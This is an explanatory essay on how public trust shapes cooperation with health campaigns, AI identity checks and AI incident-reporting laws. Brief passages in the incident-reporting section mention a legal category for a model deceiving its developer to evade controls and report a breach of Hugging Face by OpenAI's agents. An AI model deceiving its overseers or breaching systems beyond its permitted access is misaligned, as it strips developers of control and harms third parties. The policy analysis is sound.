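Between 1921 and 1956, French military doctors toured villages in what are now Cameroon, the Central African Republic, Chad, Gabon and the Republic of Congo to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease that tsetse flies carry. Their teams forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that could include a spinal tap. One of the drugs they injected, atoxyl, left up to a fifth of patients partly or completely blind. Another, Lomidine, sometimes caused gangrene or death and turned out not to prevent the disease.

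In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) used military archives to work out how often the teams had visited each area. They combined this with household surveys from 1994 to 2014, which recorded children's vaccinations and whether people agreed to a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV.

Areas that the teams visited for 15 years had lower vaccination rates than areas they never visited. The average child had received just over half of the nine vaccine doses on a list. In the visited areas, the share received was 5.8 percentage points lower, or about half a dose fewer per child. Refusals of the blood test were 5.4 percentage points higher in those areas, when the average refusal rate was only 4.8%.

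The French did not choose villages at random, so these areas might already have been different. Lowes and Montero therefore compared areas by how well their soil suited cassava relative to millet, a traditional crop. Women soaked cassava at riverbanks, where tsetse flies live, and colonial officials had noticed more sleeping sickness where people grew it, so the teams made more visits to areas with soil better suited to cassava. Soil should have little to do with whether a mother vaccinates her child today, except through those visits.

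When Lowes and Montero used only the differences in visits that soil could explain, 15 years of visits increased blood test refusals by 8.2 points. Vaccination fell by an estimated 12.5 points or so, but this could be due to chance. The estimated fall was also only about 4 points when they did not adjust for people's education and wealth, so the evidence on vaccines is weaker than the evidence on blood tests.

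Cameroon provided a check on the method because Britain, which ran a strip of the country after the First World War, did not send out teams like these. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, soil predicted vaccination and refusals on the formerly French side but had no clear link with either on the formerly British side. If soil affected people's use of medicine other than through the teams, it should have done so on both sides.

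Refusing a blood test is an imperfect sign of mistrust, since some people may be afraid of learning that they have HIV. But the pattern was similar for anaemia tests, which are much less frightening. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in heavily visited areas were also more likely than others to have had no contact with a clinic in the past year, even though they were just as likely to have one nearby.

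### A broken promise about data in Singapore

In March 2020, Singapore's government launched TraceTogether, an app that recorded which other users someone had been near. MIT Technology Review's *Singapore’s police now have access to contact tracing data* (2021) quotes the original policy, under which the data would "only be used solely for the purpose of contact tracing".

On 4 January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Singapore's parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed police to obtain data from the contact-tracing app TraceTogether for criminal investigations, as it did any other data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day. According to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, the police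 could also use data from the national check-in system and from a tracing device made for migrant workers.

Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, explained in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that the app did not track users' locations, and that it encrypted its records, kept them on the user's own device and deleted them after 25 days. These protections had not failed, but they could not stop the police from ordering someone to hand over the records. A company that promises to use passport photos only for identity checks may be in a similar position, because its privacy policy can't override a lawful order.

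The government admitted on 8 January that it had been wrong not to say that the police could get the data (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021), and promised a law to limit their access. It brought an urgent bill to parliament on 1 February, which passed the next day. The law let the police use the data only to investigate seven kinds of serious offence. Users now had a legal guarantee instead of a minister's word, but it protected them less than the original promise would have.

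In the debate, the opposition leader Pritam Singh said the government's error was failing to realise that the Code applied to the app (Singh, 2021, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*). If he was right, officials had been careless rather than dishonest. That may affect whether people believe the next promise, but the police could read their records either way. Another opposition politician, Gerald Giam, asked the minister to confirm that the government still intended to delete personal data after the pandemic (Giam, 2021, *TraceTogether and police investigations*).

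There seems to be no good evidence on whether people used TraceTogether less after the disclosure. Must Share News' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data* reports that more than 70% of people in Singapore were using the app or its token by 21 December 2020, two weeks before Tan's answer. It adds that some may have joined because the government had said all public places would soon require it.

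That makes even later user numbers hard to interpret. Someone who needs the app to enter a supermarket can keep it but distrust it and switch it off at home. Counting how many people left it running when nobody was checking would better test whether the disclosure damaged cooperation. User numbers would be similarly hard to interpret if a law required every major chatbot to check identity.

### Clinics that earned more reports in Sierra Leone

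Trust can also increase before an emergency. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with two programmes that aimed to make clinics in Sierra Leone more accountable. Under community monitoring, villagers and clinic staff met to discuss problems with the service and agree on what each side would do about them. Under the other programme, staff could win non-financial awards. The experiment covered 254 government-run clinics and the villages they served, in four districts, and compared clinics that had one of the programmes with those that had neither.

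Ebola reached the country in 2014, after the programmes had taken place. Areas whose clinics had taken part reported 62% more Ebola cases than other areas, and significantly fewer people there died of the disease.

A higher number of reported cases could mean that more people caught Ebola, that officials looked harder for cases, or that more patients came forward. Christensen and colleagues found that the evidence fitted the last explanation best. Deaths fell, which is evidence against a rise in infections, since more infections should have killed more people. The fall is weaker evidence against better detection by officials, which could also have brought patients to treatment sooner.

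Both programmes improved people's opinions of their clinics. Under community monitoring, health also improved, which suggests that the clinics were providing better care. Patients who came forward during the epidemic were therefore responding, at least partly, to clinics that had become more trustworthy.

The result also matters for judging an AI reporting scheme, because the number of reported incidents may rise when people come to trust the regulator more, even if AI systems are no more dangerous than before. A company with few reports may have safe products, or its customers may see no point in complaining.

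### Neighbours who spoke for the government in Liberia

Liberia's government had earned little public trust before it had to ask for cooperation during the same epidemic. *Public health and public trust* (Blair, Morse and Tsai) surveyed Monrovia, the capital, and found that people with low trust in the government were much less likely to take precautions against Ebola at home. Like the COVID-19 surveys, this one shows only that distrust and non-compliance were correlated.

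The government sent volunteers door to door to explain the precautions and ask people to follow them. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) used a survey conducted during the epidemic to compare residents the volunteers had reached with those they had not. Residents they had reached took more precautions, were more supportive of controversial control measures, and trusted the government more in general.

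Tsai and colleagues then conducted more than 80 interviews in 40 randomly chosen communities to find out why the campaign had worked. They concluded that residents believed the volunteers because residents could monitor them and punish them socially if they lied. MIT's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic* reports that all the volunteers worked in the communities where they lived, and that 30% of the people who spoke to them already knew them. In that article, Tsai compares the volunteers to loan guarantors.

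The main doubt is that nobody assigned the visits at random. Volunteers may have reached more people in neighbourhoods that were already well organised and willing to help, which would make the campaign look more effective than it was. Tsai and colleagues tried several statistical methods to correct for this, but none is as convincing as random assignment. The explanation for the campaign's success is less certain than the success itself because it relies on the reasons people gave interviewers.

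### How far mistrust spreads

In Pakistan and Central Africa, people withdrew from health workers who had done nothing wrong.

| Case | Who caused the harm | What people later avoided | When researchers saw the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | The CIA and a doctor working for it | Ordinary childhood vaccines and formal doctors | In children born during the following year |
| Tuskegee (disputed) | Researchers whom the US government sponsored | Doctors and hospitals in general | In the years up to 1980 |
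| Central Africa | French military doctors | Vaccines, blood tests and clinics | About 40 to 60 years after the last campaigns |

Lowes and Montero also found that people in the areas of Cameroon and Gabon that the French teams had visited more often had no less trust in their neighbours, the police, the courts, local government and a dozen other people and institutions. World Bank health projects in heavily visited areas received ratings about one step lower on a six-point scale, for example "moderately unsatisfactory" rather than "moderately satisfactory", while projects in other fields received ratings no lower than elsewhere.

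Today's nurses are no more to blame than today's police for what French doctors did before independence, so people seem to have associated the harm with a kind of activity, such as injections and blood tests, more than with the organisation responsible for it.

If AI follows this pattern, misconduct by one developer will make people less willing to cooperate with other developers that behaved well. It could also hurt an auditor or a reporting scheme that people see as part of the AI industry. A court or a long-established consumer regulator might escape most of the damage because people associate it with other work. This favors sending incident reports to a body that people already know from another context, although nobody has tested whether that works.

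### How long the damage lasts

The effect in Pakistan seems to have weakened within a couple of years. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that the fall in vaccination was smaller among children born after mid-2012. In Central Africa, the effect has persisted even though most of the people the French doctors treated have died.

The difference is likely due in part to how serious the harm was. As far as anyone knows, the vaccines in the CIA's campaign were safe, and most Pakistani parents only heard about the campaign. The French teams injected millions of people over several decades, and many villagers must have known somebody who went blind or died. The Eton, an ethnic group in central Cameroon, still have a song about the pain of the injections and the policemen who beat people afterwards.

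Families also seem to pass on mistrust. Lowes and Montero compared people in Cameroon whose own ethnic group had experienced many visits with people who only lived among such groups. Belonging to a heavily visited group appeared to matter about twice as much as living among one, though the ratio varied between versions of the analysis. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that people learn whom to distrust mainly from their parents.

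Most scandals involving AI companies will probably be closer to the Pakistani case, because people will read about them without being harmed themselves. The loss of trust may last longer among the small share of people who lose money or have their identity stolen after uploading a document.

### Whether a different messenger can restore cooperation

From mid-2012, Pakistani vaccination teams worked with local religious leaders and carried books and videos in which Muslim scholars approved of vaccines. Vaccination recovered somewhat among children born after that. The new approach may be the reason, but memories of the ruse might also have faded without it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann do not test which explanation is right.

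An experiment in Oakland, California, which Lowes and Montero describe, gives better evidence that people's response to medical advice depends on who gives it. Researchers randomly assigned black men to doctors, and the men were more likely to accept a flu vaccine and blood tests when the doctor was black. The result does not depend on assumptions about what else had changed since the Tuskegee study, because the only systematic difference between the groups was the doctor they saw.

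The Oakland and Liberian results may have different causes. A black patient may expect a black doctor to understand him or to mean well, whereas residents of Monrovia believed volunteers they could hold to account. Lowes told the American Economic Association (2021) that health campaigns in places with a history of medical abuse need a lot of support from local leaders, and that identifying the right leaders is important. The Liberian interviews suggest that one way is to look for people who would lose something if the message proved false.

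An AI company would find this hard to copy because its users live all over the world and mostly don't know each other, so it has no equivalent of a neighbour who comes to the door. Some workplaces have a closer equivalent. A nurse might report a chatbot's dangerous advice if asked by a union representative she could vote out, even if she would ignore the same request from the developer.

In Sierra Leone, the clinics with community monitoring seem to have gained patients' confidence partly by treating them better. Changing only the messenger is riskier, because a trusted messenger can bring people back to an institution that has not improved. If the institution then lets them down, they may stop trusting the messenger too. A Liberian volunteer who misled the neighbours would have had to go on living among them, while a celebrity whom a company pays to recommend its identity check risks much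 less. People who already distrust the company have good reason to notice how little the celebrity is risking.

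## Identity verification: what happened when users were asked for documents

In the first half of 2026, the chat platform Discord and the AI developer Anthropic each announced they would ask some users to prove their age or identity, and both announcements drew angry objections. Discord postponed its plan and made it less intrusive, while Anthropic went ahead. Neither has published how many people refused. The best figures on how people behave come from Britain, where visits to adult sites fell by about a third after age checks became compulsory, and some sites that did not check gained visitors.

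### Why developers want to know who their users are

A chatbot ban linked to a passport is harder to escape than one linked to an email address, which the user can easily replace. OpenAI applies this idea to organisations that build products on its models. According to 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese technology report, these organisations have needed a government ID since April 2025 to use the more advanced models, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

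Developers and lawmakers also want to protect children. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, and OpenAI gives under-18s a version of ChatGPT that reduces violent and romantic role play. CaraComp's *Age Verification Florida* (2026), a post from a company that sells face recognition, reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. The court had not ruled by early October.

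A user's identity can also matter when a model has dangerous abilities. An engineer who maintains a hospital's network and a criminal who wants to break into it may ask a model the same question about a security hole, so the developer can't tell them apart from the text alone. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester interprets Anthropic's checks as a sign that the company now sees some uses of AI as high-risk transactions, like those for which banks have long required ID. Forrester adds that a sports fan who wants a summary of a team's strategy doesn't need this level of checking.

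Each aim requires a different fact about the user. To enforce a ban, a developer has to recognise a banned user who returns. To protect children, it needs the user's age, and to control a dangerous function, it may need to know the user's job. It doesn't strictly need a name for any of these, but a passport scan reveals one.

### How a document-and-selfie check works

The user photographs a physical document, and software reads it and looks for signs of forgery. She then takes a live selfie, perhaps turning her head or blinking to show that she isn't holding up a photograph. The software measures and compares the geometry of the two faces. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the process typically took under five minutes. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs such as driving licences stored on a phone.

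Anthropic is the "data controller" for the images that Persona, its outside contractor, holds, meaning it decides how Persona may use them and how long to keep them. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example when someone appeals. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data or share it for marketing, but it makes an exception for valid legal demands, similar to the one that undid Singapore's promise about TraceTogether.

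Users therefore have to trust Anthropic to set good rules, and trust Persona to follow them and keep hackers out, without being able to check either company themselves.

### Discord's breach, retreat and relaunch

Discord is not an AI developer, but it is the best documented case of users resisting a company's request for documents. It had handled some age checks through its general customer support system, so a support contractor, 5CA, held photos of users' IDs. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had breached 5CA and obtained the IDs of about 70,000 users.

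Some reports have wrongly blamed Persona for this breach. Discord did not test Persona's software until January 2026, and only in Britain. Similarly, parents in Pakistan avoided vaccinators who had nothing to do with the CIA.

In early February 2026, Discord announced that from March it would apply settings suitable for teenagers to every account unless it could establish that the user was an adult. People whose age it couldn't work out from their account activity would have to scan their face or upload an ID to unlock everything. Users immediately brought up the breach, and within a day Discord clarified that most people would not have to do either.

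Users then found an archived notice about the Persona test. MediaPost's *Discord Clarifies, Postpones Age-Verification Rollout* reports that Discord had deleted the notice on 15 February. Gioino's *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (2026) reports that the notice told British users Persona might store their information for up to seven days, whereas Discord had been saying that vendors deleted documents quickly and usually at once.

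Researchers also found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on the open internet. The files described 269 kinds of check, including facial recognition against watchlists. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that the files were code every user's device already receives, and that clients choose which checks to use. Both companies said they had stopped working together before the discovery.

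On 24 February, Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of the year. In Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, he called users' scepticism "earned" and promised more ways to prove one's age, a public list of vendors and an explanation of how Discord estimates ages. He also said any firm estimating age from faces would have to do so entirely on the user's device, and that Persona did not meet this standard. Song disputed this, saying that Persona does offer checks on the device and that Discord was shifting responsibility for its own decisions, according to a news report republished by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group.

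*Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the relaunch began on 22 September. Discord now sorts users into age groups using signals such as how long they have had an account and what kinds of server they belong to, and expects to ask fewer than one in ten for anything more. In February it had planned to offer only a face scan or an ID, but it has since added credit cards and the age ranges that Apple and Google hold for their app stores. Adults who decline can still message their friends but can't open age-restricted content.

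The protests delayed the worldwide launch by about six months and made the age check less intrusive, but did not prevent it. They had much less effect where Discord was legally required to check ages. It introduced checks in Brazil and Texas while the worldwide plan was on hold. In Britain, every adult who wants restricted content has to confirm their age, because Discord does not use its automatic estimates there to decide who is an adult.

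### Anthropic's narrower checks

Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026. The Free Press Journal (2026) described them as a first for a major consumer chatbot. It reported that some users called the checks a "dealbreaker" and said they were cancelling or moving to competitors. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that users had also criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

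In June, Anthropic announced a new privacy policy that explicitly covers age and identity checks. It took effect on 8 July and, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, applies only to consumer accounts. The data collected in these checks can include a scan of the user's face geometry, which the Miami Herald notes is legally protected biometric information in Illinois.

Anthropic said the change affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. A spokesperson did not say how many, according to IT之家's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites outside estimates of tens of millions of monthly Claude users. The help page lists broader triggers, including access to certain functions and routine checks. Users therefore have to rely on the company's description of how it uses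 a broad power to judge how likely they are to face a check.

By August, Anthropic had extended the checks to organisations, which have to provide their legal name, address and registration number as well as an individual's ID, according to its help page. The page also no longer listed a computer's webcam as an alternative to a phone camera.

Anthropic may have avoided a retreat like Discord's because it asked relatively few people for ID. Discord announced a change to everyone's settings, so even users who would never have needed to show ID had a reason to complain.

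### Why nobody knows how many users refused

Neither company has published a refusal rate or a count of users who left because of the checks. Redact's *Discord Delays Global Age Verification to H2 2026* claims a 350% surge in deletions through its own tool after Discord's announcement. Redact sells that tool, and someone who deletes old messages may keep the account. Forrester predicts that some Claude users will switch to rivals or run models on their own computers, but gives no figures.

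Online complaints are an unreliable measure of how many users refused an ID check. A person can post that the check is a dealbreaker and then complete it because she needs Claude for a deadline, while someone else leaves without posting. Many Americans already use chatbots from companies they distrust, so counting complaints alone could easily overstate how many users left.

Discord has promised to report how many users it asks for verification and which methods they use. These figures would be more informative if Discord also reported how many people abandoned the check and how many of them were still using Discord a month later. Anthropic could learn more by first introducing a new check for a random half of eligible users and comparing how many in each half remained active.

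### What OpenAI and Google ask for

OpenAI avoids asking most ChatGPT users for documents by estimating their age. 新智元 reports that OpenAI started doing this in January 2026. In August, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies to every user it detects as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

According to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), ChatGPT estimates users' ages from the topics they often discuss, when they use it and how old their accounts are. The estimate can override the birth date a user has given. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by sending Persona a live selfie or an ID.

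| Company | Whom it asks | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users with flagged accounts, users of certain functions, some organisations | A physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Adults whom it has mistaken for teenagers | A live selfie or an ID |
| OpenAI, for developers | Organisations that want its more advanced models | A physical ID |
| Google, as of April 2026 | Nobody, for ordinary use of its Gemini chatbot | No government ID |

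Under OpenAI's approach, most people do not have to scan a passport, but the company has to analyse what they talk about. Discord says its own estimates do not use messages. Someone who distrusts OpenAI might reasonably prefer to show a document once. But an adult who refuses OpenAI's check can still use a restricted chatbot, so they lose less than they would if their account were closed.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, so a user who leaves Claude to avoid Persona could encounter it again on ChatGPT. A serious breach at Persona could also make people less willing to verify their identity with either developer.

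### What people did when Britain required age checks

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required many services to check users' ages to keep children away from pornography and certain other harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, examined the first six months in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). People completed more than 69 million checks at the 32 services in its sample between July and December, 23 times as many as in the previous half-year.

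Many people will evidently complete an age check when a website requires one. But the total leaves out everyone who saw the request and closed the page, and it may count some people more than once. It also includes people who failed, since on average the services judged only about 58% of those who completed a check to be old enough.

Traffic figures are better evidence of refusal. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the duties began. In a smaller sample of 58 sites, traffic fell sharply at those that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable at those that did not. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

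We can't treat that third as a refusal rate, because some of the lost visitors were children, whom the checks were meant to keep out. Others may have used a VPN, which can hide their visits from the British figures by making them seem to be in another country. The government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* cites an Ofcom finding that daily use of VPN apps in the UK temporarily doubled to about 1.5 million people. Some adults also gave up rather than going elsewhere, since in a survey that Ofcom cites, 47% said they had watched less pornography since the checks began.

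Ofcom thinks reluctance to share personal data explains part of the fall, but nobody has measured how much. Ofcom concludes that good age checks work at individual services but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites that don't have them.

People are probably more embarrassed to identify themselves to an adult site than to a chatbot, and they can easily find another adult site. A programmer who relies on one particular model at work has fewer alternatives. The British figures therefore don't predict how many users Claude would lose, but they suggest that a check will achieve less if a similar service doesn't require one.

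### How distrust changes the cost of a check

Distrust could cause ID checks to drive away more legitimate users. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer asks 100,000 users for ID and that 100 of them are misusing its model. If 5% of the other 99,900 refuse and leave, the developer loses 4,995 legitimate users. If distrust raises that rate to 20%, it loses 19,980.

The safety gain depends on where the misusers go. Suppose the check removes all 100, although some would probably pass with somebody else's document. If 90 of them carry on with an equally capable model elsewhere, the check has stopped only 10. If the other capable models also require ID and only 10 misusers find a way to carry on, the check has stopped 90.

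| | 90 misusers carry on elsewhere | 10 misusers carry on elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers stopped | 10 | 90 |
| Legitimate users lost per misuser stopped, if 5% refuse | About 500 | About 56 |
| Legitimate users lost per misuser stopped, if 20% refuse | About 2,000 | 222 |

In this example, distrust quadruples the number of legitimate users lost for each misuser stopped, while an easy alternative multiplies it by nine. The two problems can also reinforce each other, because legitimate users who leave may take their subscriptions to a rival that doesn't check identity, which gives the rival a commercial reason not to start.

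Whether asking for documents is worth losing customers depends on what the misusers would have done. Stopping one spammer would not justify losing 2,000 customers, but stopping an attack on a hospital could.

Distrust drives away far fewer legitimate users when the developer asks fewer people for ID. Suppose the developer can flag 1,000 suspicious accounts, including 80 of the 100 misusers, and asks only those users for ID. If refusals among the 920 legitimate users rose from 5% to 20%, the developer would lose 138 more of them, compared with 14,985 if it asked everyone. But it would miss 20 misusers, and it would have to monitor everyone's activity to decide whom to flag.

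### Designs that require less trust

Some checks don't require users to send the company a document. A phone can estimate someone's age from a selfie and report only whether they passed. Two social media services told Ofcom that they process personal data only on the user's device in this way. The face scan never reaches a server, so hackers can't steal it from one.

These estimates are least reliable near the age limit. Ofcom therefore recommends a "challenge age", as when a shop asks anyone who looks under 25 for ID. A 19-year-old who looks 17 may still have to produce a document. A check that reports only an age group also can't help a developer recognise someone it has banned.

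A digital credential can prove other facts. An organisation that already knows the user, such as a government agency or a bank, checks her details once and puts a digitally signed statement on her phone, for example that she is over 18. When a chatbot requests proof, the phone presents the statement and the developer checks the signature. The developer learns that the statement is true, but not her name or date of birth. In the more private designs, the phone proves that it holds a valid statement without revealing the statement itself, so two companies can't discover a shared customer by comparing records.

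Such a credential can also let a developer ban a user without knowing who they are. The user's phone can generate a code that stays the same for one chatbot but is different for every other service, and the developer can block that code. For access to a dangerous function, a professional body could issue a credential confirming that someone works in computer security.

However, people still have to trust the organisation that issues the credential, and someone can lend a phone to a friend. The developer also could not tell the police who was behind a code, which would hinder an investigation into a serious crime. Some digital IDs can already prove a single fact, but Anthropic does not currently accept any digital IDs.

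Even Discord's new options require users to trust some company. If a user proves her age with a credit card, the payment company Stripe sees the card number and keeps the last four digits, though Discord and the age-check firm k-ID don't see the number. She can avoid disclosing anything new by using an app store's age range, but only because Apple or Google already knows her age.

People also don't necessarily choose the option that reveals the least about them. Twelve of the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample accepted digital identity services, some of which let people reuse a check they have already passed. Only 2% of completed checks used a digital identity service, while 68% used facial age estimation. One provider dropped the digital identity option after a week because the process was long and people were abandoning it. A credential may therefore need to be as quick to use as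 a selfie before many users adopt it.

### The objection that better design is not enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital rights group, accepts that Discord's dedicated age-check vendors were an improvement on its old support system, but still opposes the checks. It argues that users can't see whether companies keep their promises, because the software is closed and audits are limited. It also expects people who rely on anonymity, such as abuse survivors and political dissidents, to say less or leave if they fear someone could trace their words to an ID.

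Open code and independent audits could address part of the first argument. An untraceable credential would address part of the second, but only for people who believe it works. A woman hiding from a violent ex-husband can't inspect the cryptography, and being wrong about it would harm her much more than it would harm most users. So the people who leave over an identity check may include many who have the best reasons to be cautious.

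EFF also points out that millions of people have no government ID, that face scans make more mistakes with people of colour, trans people and disabled people, and that newer methods such as analysing behaviour collect even more data. Better privacy does not help people who have no ID or who get a wrong result from a face scan.

EFF recommends that companies stop running identity checks wherever the law doesn't require them. That is more persuasive for a general chat service than for a model that can break into computer networks, because a developer that won't check users' identities may have to withhold that function from everyone. A developer could limit the harm from ID checks by requiring them only for the dangerous function and leaving the rest of the chatbot open to people who refuse.

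## Incident reporting: who reports, to whom, and what happens to the report

Someone who sees a chatbot give dangerous advice usually loses nothing by not reporting it, whereas someone who refuses an identity check loses access to a service. The law can make developers report the most serious incidents, whatever people think of them, but it can't compel engineers and users to report. Their willingness probably depends more on whether they trust whoever receives the report than on whether they trust the developer.

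| Who reports | What they risk by reporting | Whom they need to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Bad publicity, an investigation, a lawsuit | The regulator, mostly in borderline cases |
| Its staff | Their jobs | The recipient to protect them, and the courts if it doesn't |
| Users and bystanders | Little more than their time | The recipient to read the report and act on it |

### What American states require of developers

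California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

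Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means certain kinds of disaster, such as an autonomous cyberattack, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.
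- A model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose to one patient would probably not count.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to be below the threshold of that law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill in 2024.

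Several parties have pushed to widen the law, including OpenAI, the company responsible for the breach. In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom's order in September revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said California still needed to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

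New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines incidents almost the same way. Developers will have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents has nothing to report. The requirement in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little harder to avoid. Its 72-hour period can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, though this still depends on someone at the company having seen the evidence.

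Fines for failing to report can replace trust when an incident clearly fits the definition of a reportable incident and other people are likely to find out about it. They work less well for borderline cases that only the developer knows about, because the developer decides whether the definition applies. A developer that expects a hostile regulator has a reason to interpret the definition narrowly.

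### The European duty and its uncertain start date

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said one aim of the requirement was to build public trust in AI, and gave August 2026 as the starting date.

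The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for most of them and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by existing product safety laws (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 moved too. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, whereas Article 73 is in chapter IX. But chapter III also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so the duty probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

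Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An incident like the Hugging Face breach might therefore be reportable in Europe even though it wasn't in California.

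### Staff who report their employer

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. If she sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

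These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations but may not help if the danger breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that outside companies that test models get no protection from retaliation either. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

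A right to sue reassures only people who expect to win and can afford to wait for a ruling. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons the researchers dispute, could make others less willing to risk reporting a problem. An engineer who distrusts her managers and thinks they will bury a problem has more reason to report it to the attorney general, but also more reason to fear retaliation.

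### What happens when a member of the public reports

California lets anyone confidentially report a critical safety incident through an online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. By law, the form must ask for the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

A nurse who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose would struggle to fill in this form, because she couldn't know what the developer does internally and would have to argue that a single bad answer met a definition written for disasters. If she sent it anyway, the office wouldn't have to read it, since it "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. New York's law makes the same distinction, and neither law requires the office to reply to her.

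This seems unlikely to encourage people to report again, especially if they already doubt that the government can regulate AI. If Levi's theory is right, even a short message about what the office did could help.

There are no official figures yet on how many people or companies have used the portal. California's first annual report is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Both will contain only anonymised totals for incidents that the office has reviewed, so they would leave out unreviewed reports from the public. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests.

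Other sources don't provide the missing information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how they use this agreement are unclear. The public AI Incident Database lists 16 reports under its entry for Anthropic's security incidents, but these are articles and posts about the same disclosure, so the number mostly measures how much attention it received.

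### Why American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's instructions allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

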